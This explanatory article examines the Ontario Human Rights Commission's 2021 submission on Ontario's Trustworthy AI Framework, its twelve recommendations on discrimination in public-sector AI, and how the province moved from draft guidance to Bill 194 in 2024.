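# The Ontario Human Rights Commission's 2021 submission on Ontario's Trustworthy AI Framework

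## Spring 2021: Ontario consults on government use of AI

The *Submission on Ontario's Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (AI) Framework* is a letter that the Ontario Human Rights Commission sent to the government of Ontario, Canada, on 14 June 2021, when the government was planning rules for its own use of AI. The Commission argued that the province's duty not to discriminate already covered this use, and it made twelve recommendations, the first of which was to put the rules in legislation. Ontario passed a statute on public-sector AI in 2024, so the Commission's recommendations can now be compared with what the government did.

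### The consultation

Ena Chadha, the chief commissioner, addressed the letter to Hillary Hartley, the deputy minister at the Ontario Digital Service, the government's in-house digital team. From 7 May to 4 June 2021, the team had asked the public for views on Ontario's Trustworthy AI Framework (the Framework), a planned set of policies and rules for government use of AI. The Commission wrote ten days after the consultation closed.

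The plan had been about two years in the making. Ontario's Information and Privacy Commissioner (the Privacy Commissioner), the province's independent privacy and access-to-information regulator, recounted its history in *IPC Comments on the Ontario Government's Consultation on Ontario's Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The government consulted on a digital strategy in 2019 and released "alpha" principles for the ethical use of AI in 2020. At the end of April 2021, it published *Ontario's Digital and Data Strategy*, in which it promised the province's first AI framework. It wanted AI to make services faster and better, but it also wrote that "new risks are emerging, including discrimination, surveillance, and threats to personal privacy." The government had therefore listed discrimination first among these risks before the Commission made its submission.

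Ontario's public sector was already using AI by then, and the Privacy Commissioner gave examples. A Toronto hospital used machine learning to predict how many patients would come to its emergency department on a given day. Some universities monitored remote exams with software that looked for signs of cheating, and police forces were exploring facial recognition. The province had worked with outside organisations on counting the people in cars in toll lanes, and it ran a chatbot for businesses looking for grants. Errors in these systems could cause anything from a minor nuisance, if the chatbot misread a question, to an arrest, if a police search returned a false match.

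The government also tied the Framework to the Open Government Partnership, an international body whose member governments draw up reform commitments with civil society groups. Ontario had been a member since 2016, and the Framework was to make up the province's entire next action plan. According to the Open Government Partnership's *Action plan* (2021), which Ontario submitted that September, the plan ran to April 2022, and a community organisation, the GO Open Data Association, was to monitor progress. The arrangement gave no one a legal claim if the government fell behind.

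The Government of Ontario's *Developing Ontario's Artificial Intelligence Framework Survey Dataset* (2022) documents an open, anonymous online survey. For each of three draft commitments, the government asked respondents to rank three possible actions from most to least important, with optional comments. Respondents who thought all three actions essential still had to rank one last and could explain why only in the comment box. The research libraries' association CARL (2021) submitted a ranking through the web form and then wrote to the government separately with its comments.

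Organisations could also email papers to the AI team, and community groups hosted events online because the pandemic ruled out most in-person meetings. Amy Bihari and Cara Scarfone of the Digital Service presented the plan on 18 May at Civic Tech Toronto's *A framework for trustworthy AI use in Ontario* (2021). A panel of six people from outside government oversaw the process. In the action plan, the government counted 30 participating groups and five public meetings, and conceded that it had been unable to reach some populations.

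Advocates wrote in for some of those people. In Law Times' *Groups share submissions to consultation for proposed Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence Framework*, Lilian Bahgat of a University of Windsor legal aid clinic said that most of the clinic's clients fell behind when Ontario moved its courts and tribunals online, because they lacked stable data plans, digital skills or access to the technology. An online survey about AI would presumably have missed many of them too.

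### Three draft commitments

On its web page for the exercise, *Consultation* (2021), the government named a problem under each commitment and described what success would look like.

| Draft commitment | The problem | The promised result |
|---|---|---|
| No AI in secret | People cannot trust government AI unless they first know about it, so the government has to be open about how, when and why it uses these tools | The government is open about its use of algorithms to process applications, and people have a right to contest a decision "if an error is made" |
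| AI use Ontarians can trust | Safe use requires rules, and those who build, buy or use a system have to put guardrails in place beforehand | The government assesses its AI for risk and reduces potential harm through a framework of "world-leading best practices" |
| AI that serves all Ontarians | AI could reinforce existing discrimination, expand harmful surveillance or threaten privacy | Government AI serves the public good, and people can choose an alternative process |

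The promised results are narrower than their titles. The result under "No AI in secret" concerns algorithms that process applications, although the title suggests a rule for every system. That would leave out a camera over a toll lane or a police search of photographs. The right to contest a decision depends on there being an error. A system can disadvantage a group while working as its designers intended, and it is unclear whether the government would have counted that as an error.

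"AI that serves all Ontarians" circulated in more than one wording. The Privacy Commissioner quoted a version that was partly an economic promise about AI in general, under which Ontarians would "benefit economically and socially" from it. The Commission quoted a version about how the state treats people, in which government use of AI "reflects and protects the rights and values of Ontarians".

The government also had not settled what it meant by AI. It used "AI" and "algorithm" side by side, and the Privacy Commissioner pointed out that the two differ. An algorithm is any set of instructions for solving a problem. A program that checks a benefit application against fixed criteria is an algorithm, but most people would not call it AI. A Framework that covered all algorithms would apply to much of ordinary administration, while one that covered only AI might miss a crude but harmful formula.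 The Privacy Commissioner did not take a side, but asked the government to state which it intended to cover and which institutions the Framework would bind.

The government wrote, "To start, we will create guidelines for the government's use of AI," and it did not present a draft law. Legislation came up only indirectly, in an action under which officials would recommend ways to update Ontario's "rules, laws and guidance". Another action was to assess whether the government should prohibit AI in some uses where vulnerable people faced extremely high risk. The list also included firmer proposals, such as rights to contest a decision or to opt out, but the government had not said what legal form they would take. The form matters because the government can rewrite a guideline without a vote in the legislature, and a person harmed when an official ignores one generally cannot sue over it.

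### What the Human Rights Code already required

Ontario's *Human Rights Code* (1990) (the Code) already applied to these systems, though it wasn't written with computers in mind. It gives every person a right to equal treatment without discrimination in five areas: services, goods and facilities; housing; contracts; employment; and membership in unions, trade associations and self-governing professions. In services, the prohibited grounds are race and colour; citizenship, ancestry, and ethnic or place of origin; creed; disability; age; family and marital status; and sex, sexual orientation, and gender identity or expression. Housing adds the receipt of public assistance, and employment adds a record of offences. The Commission calls people who share one of these characteristics a Code-protected group.

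The list has grown over time. The legal text *Human Rights (Rights and Responsibilities)* traces it to a 1962 statute with six grounds, all related to race, religion or origin. The same text notes that the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, the part of the constitution that protects individual rights, applies directly only to government action, while the Code also binds companies and private individuals. A firm that sells a hiring tool to a school board is therefore not exempt from the Code just because it is private.

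Most government uses of AI would come under the Code's provisions on services or employment, but there are gaps. The Code defines "age" as 18 or over, so a child whom an AI system treats badly because of her age cannot claim age discrimination, though she may have a claim based on race or disability. The definition of "services" excludes taxes, fees and other payments that the law imposes.

A breach does not require an intent to discriminate. The standard Canadian example is the case of Mrs. O'Malley, who was a full-time sales clerk in ladies' wear at Simpsons-Sears in Kingston, Ontario, as Juriansz recounts in the *Ottawa Law Review*. The store required all its full-time clerks to work on Saturdays. It had a sound business reason for the rule and no ill will towards her faith, but her religion forbade Saturday work, and she lost her full-time job. In 1985 the Supreme Court of Canada held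 that this was discrimination because of the rule's effect on her. Lawyers call this adverse-effect discrimination, which occurs when a neutral rule or tool disadvantages a protected group, even unintentionally.

The legislature rewrote the Code after O'Malley made her complaint, and section 11 now covers such cases as "constructive discrimination". The test has two stages. A person first has to identify a "requirement, qualification or factor" that is not itself discrimination on a prohibited ground but results in the exclusion, restriction or preference of a group she belongs to. The rule then breaches her rights unless it is reasonable and made in good faith. That defence is hard to establish because the organisation also has to show that it could not accommodate the group's needs without undue hardship, judged only by cost, outside funding, and health and safety.

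This wording does not require that a human applied the rule. "Factor" is a broad word, and it seems to cover a variable in a scoring formula about as well as a line in a staff manual. Motive is also irrelevant, so the wording can cover software, which has no motives. The Ontario Human Rights Commission's policy on family status says more generally that a discriminatory effect is enough. Such an effect is hard to prove in practice, because showing that a system excludes a group requires figures on how it treats different groups, and usually only the organisation that runs the system could produce them.

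### Why the Code outranks other Ontario laws

Section 47 makes the Code binding on the provincial government. It also gives the Code priority over any conflicting Ontario law, unless that law specifically states that it applies despite the Code. The leading decision is the Supreme Court of Canada's *Tranchemontagne v. Ontario (Director, Disability Support Program)* (2006).

Robert Tranchemontagne and Norman Werbeski had applied for disability income support under a statute that excluded people whose only substantial restriction came from dependence on alcohol or drugs. Officials turned both men down, and the Social Benefits Tribunal dismissed their appeals because it found that they suffered from alcoholism. The men wanted to argue that the exclusion broke the Code, but the tribunal thought it had no power to consider this. The Supreme Court ruled four to three that the tribunal had this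 power and had to use it, and sent the case back without deciding whether the exclusion was discriminatory.

Justice Michel Bastarache, writing for the majority, called the Code "fundamental, quasi-constitutional law". He explained that, unlike a law that conflicts with the constitution, which was never valid, a law that conflicts with the Code remains valid but does not apply to the case at hand, because the legislature supplied a "tie-breaker" between its own statutes. The three dissenting judges accepted that the Code comes first but disagreed with the majority about whether this tribunal could use it to set aside part of a statute.

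A ministry could not defend a discriminatory AI system by showing that it had followed the government's guidelines. Ontario's Human Rights Code would override even a new AI statute unless the legislature included an express exception.

One detail in the judgment bears on automated decisions, although the case involved none. The letters refusing the two men support gave only the reason that they did not count as disabled, with no mention of alcoholism. The men seem to have found out the real reason when the other side had to disclose its documents. Bastarache observed that applicants "will not always realize that they are victims of discrimination." A person scored by an undisclosed algorithm is in at least as weak a position. The Code's primacy determines which rule prevails once somebody raises a conflict, but it does not help that person find out that a conflict exists.

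### Who advises and who decides

The Human Rights Tribunal of Ontario, rather than the Commission, rules on individual complaints. Since June 2008, people who believe somebody has violated their rights under the Code have applied directly to the Tribunal, which can order a remedy.

The Commission's work is broader and mostly comes earlier. Under the Code it publishes policies, educates the public and does research. It may also review any Ontario statute, regulation or government program and recommend changes, though it cannot order the government to adopt them. A letter about a planned AI framework fits within that role. The Commission can also hold public inquiries, in which its investigators may enter premises other than homes without a warrant, request documents, question people, and use an organisation's own data systems to produce readable records. It may bring its own case before the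 Tribunal or intervene in someone else's. It intervened in Tranchemontagne, and in *Supreme Court rules government tribunals must apply "Human Rights Code"* (2006) it welcomed the result as a victory for its argument that every tribunal must respect the Code.

The Commission also drew on work by the Law Commission of Ontario (the Law Commission), an independent law reform agency. The Law Commission had held events on AI in the justice system since 2019 and, as it notes in *Accountable AI*, ran a workshop with the Ontario Digital Service in late 2020. The Law Commission of Ontario (2021) filed its own submission on 4 June, the last day of the consultation, listing early public commitments it wanted from the province.

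## June 2021: the Commission's argument and its twelve recommendations

In its letter of 14 June 2021, signed by Ena Chadha, the Ontario Human Rights Commission wrote that AI systems can absorb bias from their developers or from the data they learn from, and gave employment screening and facial recognition as examples. When a government uses a flawed system for public services, it can worsen existing disparities or create new ones, and people may lose trust in public institutions. Human rights law already forbids such discrimination, so Ontario had to adopt AI in a way that met its existing obligations. The Commission wanted the new rules to spell those obligations out.

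This account of where bias comes from omits the goal set for a system. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association, an advocacy group, pointed out in its *Consultation Submission regarding Ontario’s Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2021) that harm can start with that goal, before anyone writes code or trains the system. It cited Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, which describes systems for vulnerable people that worked exactly as intended. Their designers had put efficiency first, and some people lost essential medical support.

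The Commission listed international conventions, the Charter, the Code and two federal statutes as the relevant law. The federal statutes mostly cover federally regulated employers and services, so an Ontario ministry or school board would mainly be concerned with the Charter and the Code. The Commission did not directly explain why Ontario needed new rules if the Code already applied. The Law Commission of Ontario, in *Ontario’s Trustworthy AI Framework* (2021), argued that individual lawsuits, best practices and existing laws could not deal with AI's risks comprehensively. That seems right, because adverse-effect discrimination is hard to prove without figures that only the government holds. Several of the twelve recommendations would have forced the government to produce those figures.

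The Commission also wrote that organisations using AI "are liable for any adverse impacts based on Code grounds", even if a third party designs the tool, houses the data or does the analysis. It cited no case, but the claim fits the Code, under which employers and service providers are responsible for how they treat people, whoever wrote their software. "Any" overstates this liability, though, because the Code allows a defence of undue hardship. A ministry that took the claim seriously would want a contract that let it test the tools it bought. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario warned that suppliers sometimes withhold details of their models as intellectual property.

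### Policing and health care

The Commission's concerns were about AI in policing, health care and education. In policing, it worried about facial recognition and predictive policing, which uses software to forecast crimes or who is likely to commit them. Its main example was a tool that bases a person's risk level on how often the police have stopped them. Someone with several stops becomes "known to police", whether or not the police found anything.

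In a hypothetical example, two groups of 1,000 people behave identically, but over a year the police make 100 stops in group A and 300 in group B, spread at random within each group. A tool that adds one point per stop gives members of group B three times as many points on average. If the tool labels everyone with two or more stops as high risk, the gap widens, with about 5 people labelled in group A and about 37 in group B. If officers then watch the labelled people more closely, they will stop them more often, and the groups' scores will be further apart the next year.

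That database counts police decisions to stop people, so it is a mistake to treat it as a measure of how those people behave. Checking the records for errors would not reveal the mistake, because every figure could be correct. The Commission asked for risk information that was "transparent, accurate, valid and reliable", and the problem in this example is validity. To expose it, an auditor would need a measure of conduct that did not depend on stops, which is hard to get.

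The Commission did not name a police force or a product, but the Canadian Civil Liberties Association called Canadian police use of Clearview AI a particular concern. The company matches faces against more than three billion images taken from the internet.

On health care, the Commission described unequal access to services and worse outcomes for Code-protected groups. It recalled its advice on COVID Alert, a phone app that warned people of possible exposure to the virus, and its earlier call for data on how the pandemic affected different groups. The Commission cited no health care algorithm that had failed, but these points are relevant to a government that plans to use AI in hospitals, since a model trained on unequal care may learn to repeat it.

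### The Peel hiring algorithm

The example from education was more specific and concerned the Peel District School Board, which runs public schools in Brampton, Mississauga and Caledon, near Toronto. In November 2019 Ontario's education minister, Stephen Lecce, announced a review of the board, which was struggling with anti-Black racism and conflict among its leaders. Chadha was one of the three reviewers, though in the 2021 letter she called it the minister's review and did not mention her role.

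In *Examen du Peel District School Board*, the French text of their report, Chadha, Herbert and Richard (2020) described a board with 155,000 students and nearly 17,000 staff. About 83% of its secondary students were racialised, the usual Canadian term for people of colour, compared with about 25% of its staff in a 2016 census. Principals hired most of the teachers for their own schools. Candidates applied through an online portal, where an algorithm assessed them. The reviewers heard that the algorithm selected people whose profiles matched those of earlier successful hires. This reproduced the board's past preferences and could eliminate qualified racialised candidates.

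An algorithm can do this without any information about race. If most past hires had gone to the same few universities, for instance, it would favour graduates of those universities. Past hiring at Peel was also a poor model to copy. Many people told the reviewers about favouritism and nepotism, and a 2018 audit had found irregularities, such as missing scores or inconsistent interview questions, in half of the board's hiring files.

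However, the reviewers did not report testing the algorithm or give any figures on whom it had rejected. They recommended that the board find out within six months whether its application process was eliminating qualified racialised candidates, announce the answer at a public meeting, and fix any problem within a year. According to the Government of Ontario's *Reports from the review of the Peel District School Board*, the minister followed up on 13 March 2020 with 27 binding directions, the last of which required this check. Bruce Rodrigues, whom the minister later put in charge of the board, wrote in the Government of Ontario's *Final report* that the ministry had received the results in October 2020 and confirmed that the work was complete, but he did not say what the results were.

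The Commission's wording became firmer over time. In the French text of 2020, the reviewers wrote only that the algorithm could eliminate qualified candidates. In June 2021 the Commission wrote that it "appeared to inappropriately screen out" such people. In a later submission on Bill 149, an employment bill, the Commission wrote that the technology "had inappropriately screened out" candidates, still relying on the 2020 review. The case illustrates well how a hiring tool can discriminate, but it is unclear whether this one did, or how often.

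### Legislation and its reach (recommendations 1 to 4)

Recommendation 1 was to enact the Framework in legislation and regulations. Until then, the Commission wanted the government to take any further steps on AI "with caution", especially in high-risk areas such as services for vulnerable communities. It did not define caution, so a ministry could presumably buy a risky system and still claim to have acted with caution.

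The Law Commission wanted a much stricter rule for this interim period. The province would not buy, operate or deploy any high-risk AI until it had adopted the Framework, and systems already in use would not be exempt. The Law Commission took its definition of high risk from a list in the European Commission's draft AI law of April 2021. The list covered police risk assessments, decisions about public benefits, and software that screens job applications, the kind of software Peel had used.

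There is a decent case for starting with guidelines instead, because officials can write them quickly and correct them as they learn, while a legislature that acts early may leave a bad definition in law for years. The Privacy Commissioner called guidelines an important early step and asked only for clarity about how the Framework would fit with existing and future laws, not for an AI statute. Even the Law Commission praised the government for moving in stages. But it thought guidelines were too vague and too dependent on voluntary compliance to prevent harm on their own, and the Canadian Civil Liberties Association called rules and guidance "inadequate without the force of law behind them".

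The stronger reason for a statute is that many of the Commission's recommendations could not work without one. For example, an internal guideline cannot give an outside body the power to investigate ministries. The Commission's proposal also allowed flexibility, because the legislature could put the main duties in the statute and leave technical details to regulations, which the cabinet or a minister can change without a vote. But if the legislature left the main duties to regulations as well, those duties would bind no one until the cabinet or a minister made the regulations.

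Under recommendation 2, the government would consult human rights experts, including the Commission, and representatives of Code-protected groups at every stage of drafting. Officials would have to show them early drafts, while the main choices could still change.

Recommendation 3 was that the law should recognise human rights principles and commit the government to dealing with systemic bias, including bias from systems that fail to account for a group's particular needs. The Code only partly protects two of the groups named, children and low-income communities, and a new AI law could have protected them better.

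Recommendation 4 was that the framework cover municipal as well as provincial government, along with agencies and services such as schools, police, hospitals, jails, transport and social assistance. Rules that covered only ministries would not have applied to Peel. The Law Commission also wanted to include municipalities, police services and child welfare agencies, which it said had deployed some of the riskiest systems elsewhere. It wanted courts and tribunals covered too.

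### Limits and definitions (recommendations 5 and 6)

In recommendation 5 the Commission asked for "strict limits" on measures that cause harm or infringe rights, including surveillance, biometric technologies (which identify people by their faces or other bodily features) and data collection. It did not propose to ban any particular use. For a human rights body this was surprisingly mild, and the other three organisations went further:

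- The Canadian Civil Liberties Association wanted to prohibit police use of facial recognition for mass surveillance, and AI that manipulates people or exploits vulnerable groups. It wanted Indigenous, Black and other affected communities to help decide which other risks were too high.
- The Law Commission supported prohibiting most "real time" uses of facial recognition and biometric identification. It also suggested that the province consider banning systems that disproportionately harm vulnerable groups, or at least treating them as high-risk.
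- The Privacy Commissioner asked the government to consider prohibitions, at least temporary ones, wherever AI might seriously harm the human rights of Ontarians in general. The government had proposed only to look at cases where vulnerable groups faced extreme risk. Her example was California's three-year ban on facial recognition in police body cameras.

A ban is easier to enforce than a limit, because an inspector only has to establish that a police force uses the technology, while a limit requires someone to judge whether each use goes too far.

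In Recommendation 6, the Commission asked for plain-language definitions of technical terms, including AI, automated decision-making and data. It proposed no definitions of its own for the law, though elsewhere in the letter it used a federal description of AI as technology that does tasks ordinarily requiring "biological brainpower". That description would be hard to apply to a spreadsheet. The Privacy Commissioner supplied more usable wording, including the federal definition of automated decision-making as technology that "assists or replaces the judgement of human decision-makers". Without the word "assists", a ministry could avoid the rules by having an employee approve whatever the software recommended.

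### A public catalogue and disaggregated data (recommendations 7 and 8)

In Recommendation 7, the Commission called for a mandatory public catalogue of "any and all AI systems used by the government". Each entry would explain in plain language what the system was for, how the government used it, what information it collected, and what officials had done to reduce discriminatory effects. Every public body would first have to list its AI systems, including AI features in software it had bought for other reasons, and keep the list up to date. The Commission provided for no exceptions, whereas the Privacy Commissioner thought some secrecy might be justified, for instance for cybersecurity.

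The catalogue would help people find out which systems might affect them. It would not give them enough information to challenge a decision, because a person could learn that a ministry used a scoring system without learning that it had scored her. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association wanted people facing an automated decision to receive a prominent notice with information on how to complain or appeal. The Privacy Commissioner called knowing that a system exists "only a first step", and wanted the government to show publicly whether each system achieved its purpose.

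Under Recommendation 8, the most distinctive on the list, the government would collect and publish data on its use of AI, broken down by Code-protected group and other social characteristics. For a hiring tool, this would mean counting how many people of each race, sex and age group applied, passed the screening and got the job. The Commission had long called for similar figures on police stops, segregation in jails and child welfare. Among the other three, only the Law Commission raised the idea, and only as one of several provisions a law might include.

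A person needs figures like these to show that a neutral-looking tool excludes her group. But to produce them, the government has to ask people about their race, disability or sexual orientation, and some will refuse or worry about where the answers go. This is in tension with the limits on data collection in recommendation 5. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association wanted the government to collect as little personal information as possible, and to reuse information people had to provide for a benefit only if they opted in. The two aims are compatible if officials keep the demographic answers apart from the decision files and use them only for checking the tool, but the Commission did not discuss this. Even then, a published table could identify someone from a small group in a small town.

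### Oversight and remedies (recommendations 9 and 10)

Under recommendation 9, legislation would set up independent monitoring by an oversight body. The body would make sure that impact assessments and bias audits continued throughout a system's use and that the public saw the results. It would also have jurisdiction over systemic issues. It would need technical staff, a budget, and legal access to systems and records, including those of suppliers. The Commission did not say whether it meant a new body, itself or another existing regulator. Nor did it say whether the body could order a ministry to switch a system off or only publish a critical report.

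The other submissions are broadly similar. The Law Commission said a statute should provide for independent oversight, among other things. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association wanted mandatory audits, with consequences for public bodies that failed to comply. Privacy Commissioner Kosseim (2021), writing to Treasury Board president Peter Bethlenfalvy, gave the most thought to who would do the work. Her office, the Human Rights Commission and the Ombudsman already had overlapping roles, and the province was also planning a Data Authority. She warned that poor coordination would confuse people who wanted to contest a decision.

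An auditor would also need to know what counts as bias, and the Commission gave no measure or threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 white and 100 racialised people apply for teaching jobs, and that 60 of the white applicants and 50 of the racialised applicants are qualified. A screening tool passes 48 white and 40 racialised applicants, all of them qualified. The tool favours white applicants if the auditor compares overall pass rates, which are 48% and 40%. It treats the groups equally if the auditor compares pass rates among qualified applicants, which are 80% for both. An auditor could defend either measure, but the second depends on a fair judgment of who was qualified.

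The Code does not set a numerical threshold either, and a single threshold would probably work badly for some services. But the Commission could have asked the oversight body to set measures for each type of system. Without them, a ministry could choose the measure that made its own system look best.

Recommendation 10 called for a whistleblower channel, which the Privacy Commissioner also wanted, with protection against reprisals. It also called for an accessible public process for "hearing, adjudicating and remedying systemic issues related to AI". A group of rejected job applicants might use this process to challenge a whole screening system, even if none of them could prove that the software had caused their own rejection.

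The Commission did not ask for a right to contest an individual decision. It may have thought this unnecessary, since the Human Rights Tribunal already heard individual discrimination claims and the government had itself proposed a right to contest. But someone who loses a benefit because a system confused her with another person has not necessarily suffered discrimination, so the Tribunal may be unable to help her. The Privacy Commissioner wanted people to be able to contest an inaccuracy whatever its cause. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association proposed rights to an explanation, to human intervention and to opt out of automated decisions, with limited exceptions. In its later submission on Bill 149, the Commission came somewhat closer to these proposals by asking that employers tell applicants, on request, how AI had used their personal information.

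### Targets and repeated consultation (recommendations 11 and 12)

In Recommendation 11, the Commission asked for performance indicators, with regular public re-evaluation, to measure progress on the three draft commitments. The Law Commission asked for much the same. Neither named an indicator, and the choice would matter because, for example, the number of systems in the public catalogue would be easy to publish but would not show whether any of them discriminated.

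In Recommendation 12, the Commission called for meaningful public consultation, with particular attention to the people most affected, before the government carried out each step of the Framework or put any AI system into use. Such consultation makes sense for a tool that helps decide who receives disability support, but the recommendation, read literally, would also apply to the province's chatbot for businesses looking for grants. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association preferred rules that became stricter as the risk rose, and noted that civil society groups have far fewer resources than industry for long technical discussions. If the government consulted on every minor system, these groups would probably have less time for the dangerous ones.

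## July 2021 to November 2024: from draft commitments to a statute

After the consultation, the Government of Ontario summarised the feedback on its web page. Under each draft commitment it printed an unattributed quotation, and the one under "AI use Ontarians can trust" is the Commission's third recommendation, almost in full. In it, the Commission asks the government to recognise human rights principles "in the legislation and Framework", but the officials' own summary points did not mention a law. Those points did include other things the Commission had wanted, such as a public inventory of systems, plain-language definitions, independent review and regular audits. They left out its requests for data broken down by Code-protected group and a channel for whistleblowers.

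The government also published the survey rankings. These actions came first:

- Under "No AI in secret", respondents put first giving people rights to address bias, such as a right to contest a decision or to opt out.
- Under "AI use Ontarians can trust", they chose continuous testing of algorithms for bias and risk.
- Under "AI that serves all Ontarians", they chose requiring organisations to reduce potential harms, for instance through rules on data sets and documentation.

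The Commission's letter was close to the survey results on testing and reducing harm. It differed on individual rights, because the Commission had not asked for a right to contest a decision. Recommending updates to Ontario's laws and considering whether to prohibit some uses of AI each ranked second under their respective commitments. The survey is weak evidence of what Ontarians wanted, because the government published the order of the answers without vote counts and the people who fill in an open online survey about AI are not a representative sample.

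### Two open government commitments

That autumn the government narrowed its plan. The Government of Ontario's *Summary* of its 2021–22 Open Government plan listed two commitments, neither of which involved a statute. The government would consult the public on how to put its draft AI guidance into practice, and it would improve its inventory of AI and algorithms through research with users. The inventory partly met the Commission's call for a public catalogue. The minister also promised a risk assessment model and ways for people to challenge decisions made by AI, but set no dates for either.

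The Open Government Partnership's *Guide implementation of Ontario’s Alpha Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance through public consultation* lists four milestones for the guidance commitment. The government would publish a new version of its ethical principles, write the guidance into existing internal rules by December 2021, hold another consultation by January 2022, and finish an adoption plan by April 2022. The institutions listed as involved included the Law Commission and the province's Anti-Racism Directorate, but not the Human Rights Commission, which had asked for a role at every stage.

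It is unclear how many of these milestones the government met, and the commitment has no inception report. Later descriptions suggest the work ran late. In May 2023 the Commission and the Privacy Commissioner still referred to "draft principles and guidelines", and in November 2024 the Privacy Commissioner still called the Framework a draft.

### The 2023 call for binding rules

On 25 May 2023, the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario and the Ontario Human Rights Commission appealed publicly to the government in their *Joint statement by the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario* (2023). They praised the 2021 Framework as a foundation but wrote that Ontario urgently needed "a binding set of robust and granular rules" for public-sector AI. The European Union and the federal government were working on AI laws at the time, but neither proposal would have covered Ontario's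 public sector. The two bodies also warned that AI can perpetuate bias even when an organisation has removed identifying details from the data.

The statement was firmer than the Privacy Commissioner's position in 2021, when she called guidelines an important early step. It still left the legal form open, since a government can bind its ministries by internal directive as well as by statute. The two bodies also promised to coordinate their work, which had been a concern of hers in 2021.

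In reply, a spokesperson for the responsible minister said the government was developing a trustworthy AI framework, according to Global News' *Ontario urged to develop ‘guardrails’ on public sector use of AI* (2023). The government had been consulting on that framework two years earlier.

In February 2024, the Ontario Human Rights Commission made a similar case in its submission on Bill 149. It asked that employers test hiring AI for compliance with privacy and human rights law before using it, and suspend any system that broke that law.

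### The Commission's response to Bill 194

Todd McCarthy, the Minister of Public and Business Service Delivery, introduced Bill 194 on 13 May 2024. The bill amended the province's public-sector privacy law and created the Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024 (the 2024 Act), which covered cyber security, AI and children's data. The Commission had asked for legislation in 2021, but the AI provisions in this bill consisted mostly of powers to make regulations. The preamble stated that public-sector AI should benefit people "while protecting privacy" and did not mention human rights.

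Patricia DeGuire, by then the chief commissioner, sent McCarthy four recommendations in the Ontario Human Rights Commission's *Bill 194, Strengthening Cyber Security and Building Trust in the Public Sector*. She wanted the preamble to name the Charter and the Code. She also wanted the law to require human rights impact assessments. The bill let the cabinet prescribe steps for managing AI risks, and she proposed that those steps always include an assessment of the effects on Charter and Code rights. As a precedent, she cited Ontario's 2019 police services statute, whose principles include safeguarding those rights. The legislature mentioned the Code in that statute even though the Code outranks it too.

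The second recommendation was to write six principles into the statute, requiring public-sector AI to be valid and reliable, safe, privacy protective, transparent, accountable and human rights affirming. The Commission attributed all six to the 2023 joint statement, but the published statement listed only safety, privacy, accountability, transparency and human rights. Adding validity was sensible, and the Commission had already asked in 2021 for police risk information to be valid.

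The Commission's position on explainability went well beyond its 2021 letter. A public body would have to be able to explain both a system's overall logic and its individual decisions before using the system. People who used a service could ask how the system had used their personal information. The body would also have to keep its data long enough for them to act on the answer, because people have one year to apply to the Human Rights Tribunal. The Commission gave the example of a child welfare worker with an automated risk score, who cannot review the score properly unless she knows which variables went into it and how the system weighed them for that family. A strict rule of this kind would exclude any system whose supplier could not explain its results, which the Commission may well have intended.

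Finally, the Commission asked what the government would do if a public body kept using a system that was unreliable, unsafe or unlawful. It suggested that the government might order a pause or impose stricter conditions, and it wanted the bill to spell out these powers. It also supported complete bans in some circumstances, whereas in 2021 it had asked only for "strict limits".

The four recommendations did not repeat the 2021 requests to publish data by Code-protected group or to create an independent oversight body, though the Privacy Commissioner argued for independent oversight in her own submission.

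### Policing, social assistance and the Dutch benefits case

The government planned to start with schools, hospitals and children's aid societies. The Commission agreed but wanted to add policing and social assistance. Its main example for social assistance came from the Netherlands, where the tax authority had wrongly investigated 20,000 families for child-benefit fraud. The authority's algorithmic system subjected people to special scrutiny because of their ethnicity or dual nationality. About 10,000 families had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and some people lost their jobs or went bankrupt. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in 2021. In the *OHRC submission to the Standing Committee on Justice Policy on Bill 194* (2024), DeGuire cited a report that more than a thousand children had ended up in foster care.

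The Commission's second example was a Danish system for detecting welfare fraud, which led to about 50,000 investigations. Only 8% ended in any punishment, but officials suspended people's benefits during the investigations. A false alarm can therefore seriously harm a person even if a human later corrects it.

The Commission's evidence on health care was also better than in 2021, when it had named no system that had failed. It now cited American hospital networks that had used AI to score how much care patients needed. Hospitals had been spending less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, and the algorithm treated the lower spending as a sign of better health, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same care. The Commission returned to more cautious wording about the Peel hiring algorithm, which it said "may have" screened out qualified racialised candidates.

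The Law Commission wanted the bill to cover police, courts and tribunals explicitly. It argued that otherwise police could adopt facial recognition and courts could adopt automated bail assessments without meeting the bill's accountability requirements. Its lawyer Ryan Fritsch told Law360 that he was not too worried about AI in a spell checker but was "very worried" about AI that decides who gets bail.

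### Why the government preferred regulations

In a May 2024 backgrounder, which the Commission quoted, the ministry wrote that it was considering requirements to tell people when they were dealing with AI. Because AI can be biased, it was also considering a rule that decisions made by AI would "always have a channel for human review". Under the bill, such requirements would come later, in regulations.

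McCarthy gave his reasons to a legislative committee on 14 November 2024, saying that AI and cyber attacks were changing so quickly that the government had to be "nimble and agile" (Legislative Assembly of Ontario, 2024). He promised to consult experts and the Privacy Commissioner on the regulations and to post proposed regulations on a public registry. His argument for flexibility has some merit, since generative AI spread widely only after the 2021 consultation, and a detailed statute from that year would probably have needed amending by 2024.

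Patricia Kosseim, the Privacy Commissioner, accepted the need for flexible regulations when she testified later that morning. But she could not imagine Ontario ever wanting its AI to be anything other than transparent, safe and respectful of human rights, so she saw no reason to leave those principles out of the statute. Nabilah Chowdhury of CIFAR, a Canadian research institute that supported the bill, said that a principles-based approach would let Ontario respond to new technology without frequent amendments. McCarthy's argument works well for technical standards, which go out of date, but it is a much weaker reason to omit six general principles.

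Chris Glover, an opposition member, asked McCarthy whether he would add a statement on human rights. McCarthy replied that the bill already drew on the Framework and input from the Human Rights Commission. When Glover asked again, McCarthy answered that "the bill speaks for itself."

The committee debated and voted on amendments a week later, on 21 November (Legislative Assembly of Ontario, 2024). Glover moved that the minister develop a governance framework to ensure that public-sector AI respected privacy and human rights. Brian Riddell, speaking for the government, said that this would duplicate existing rules and make it harder to adapt. The six government members voted against the amendment, and only Glover voted for it.

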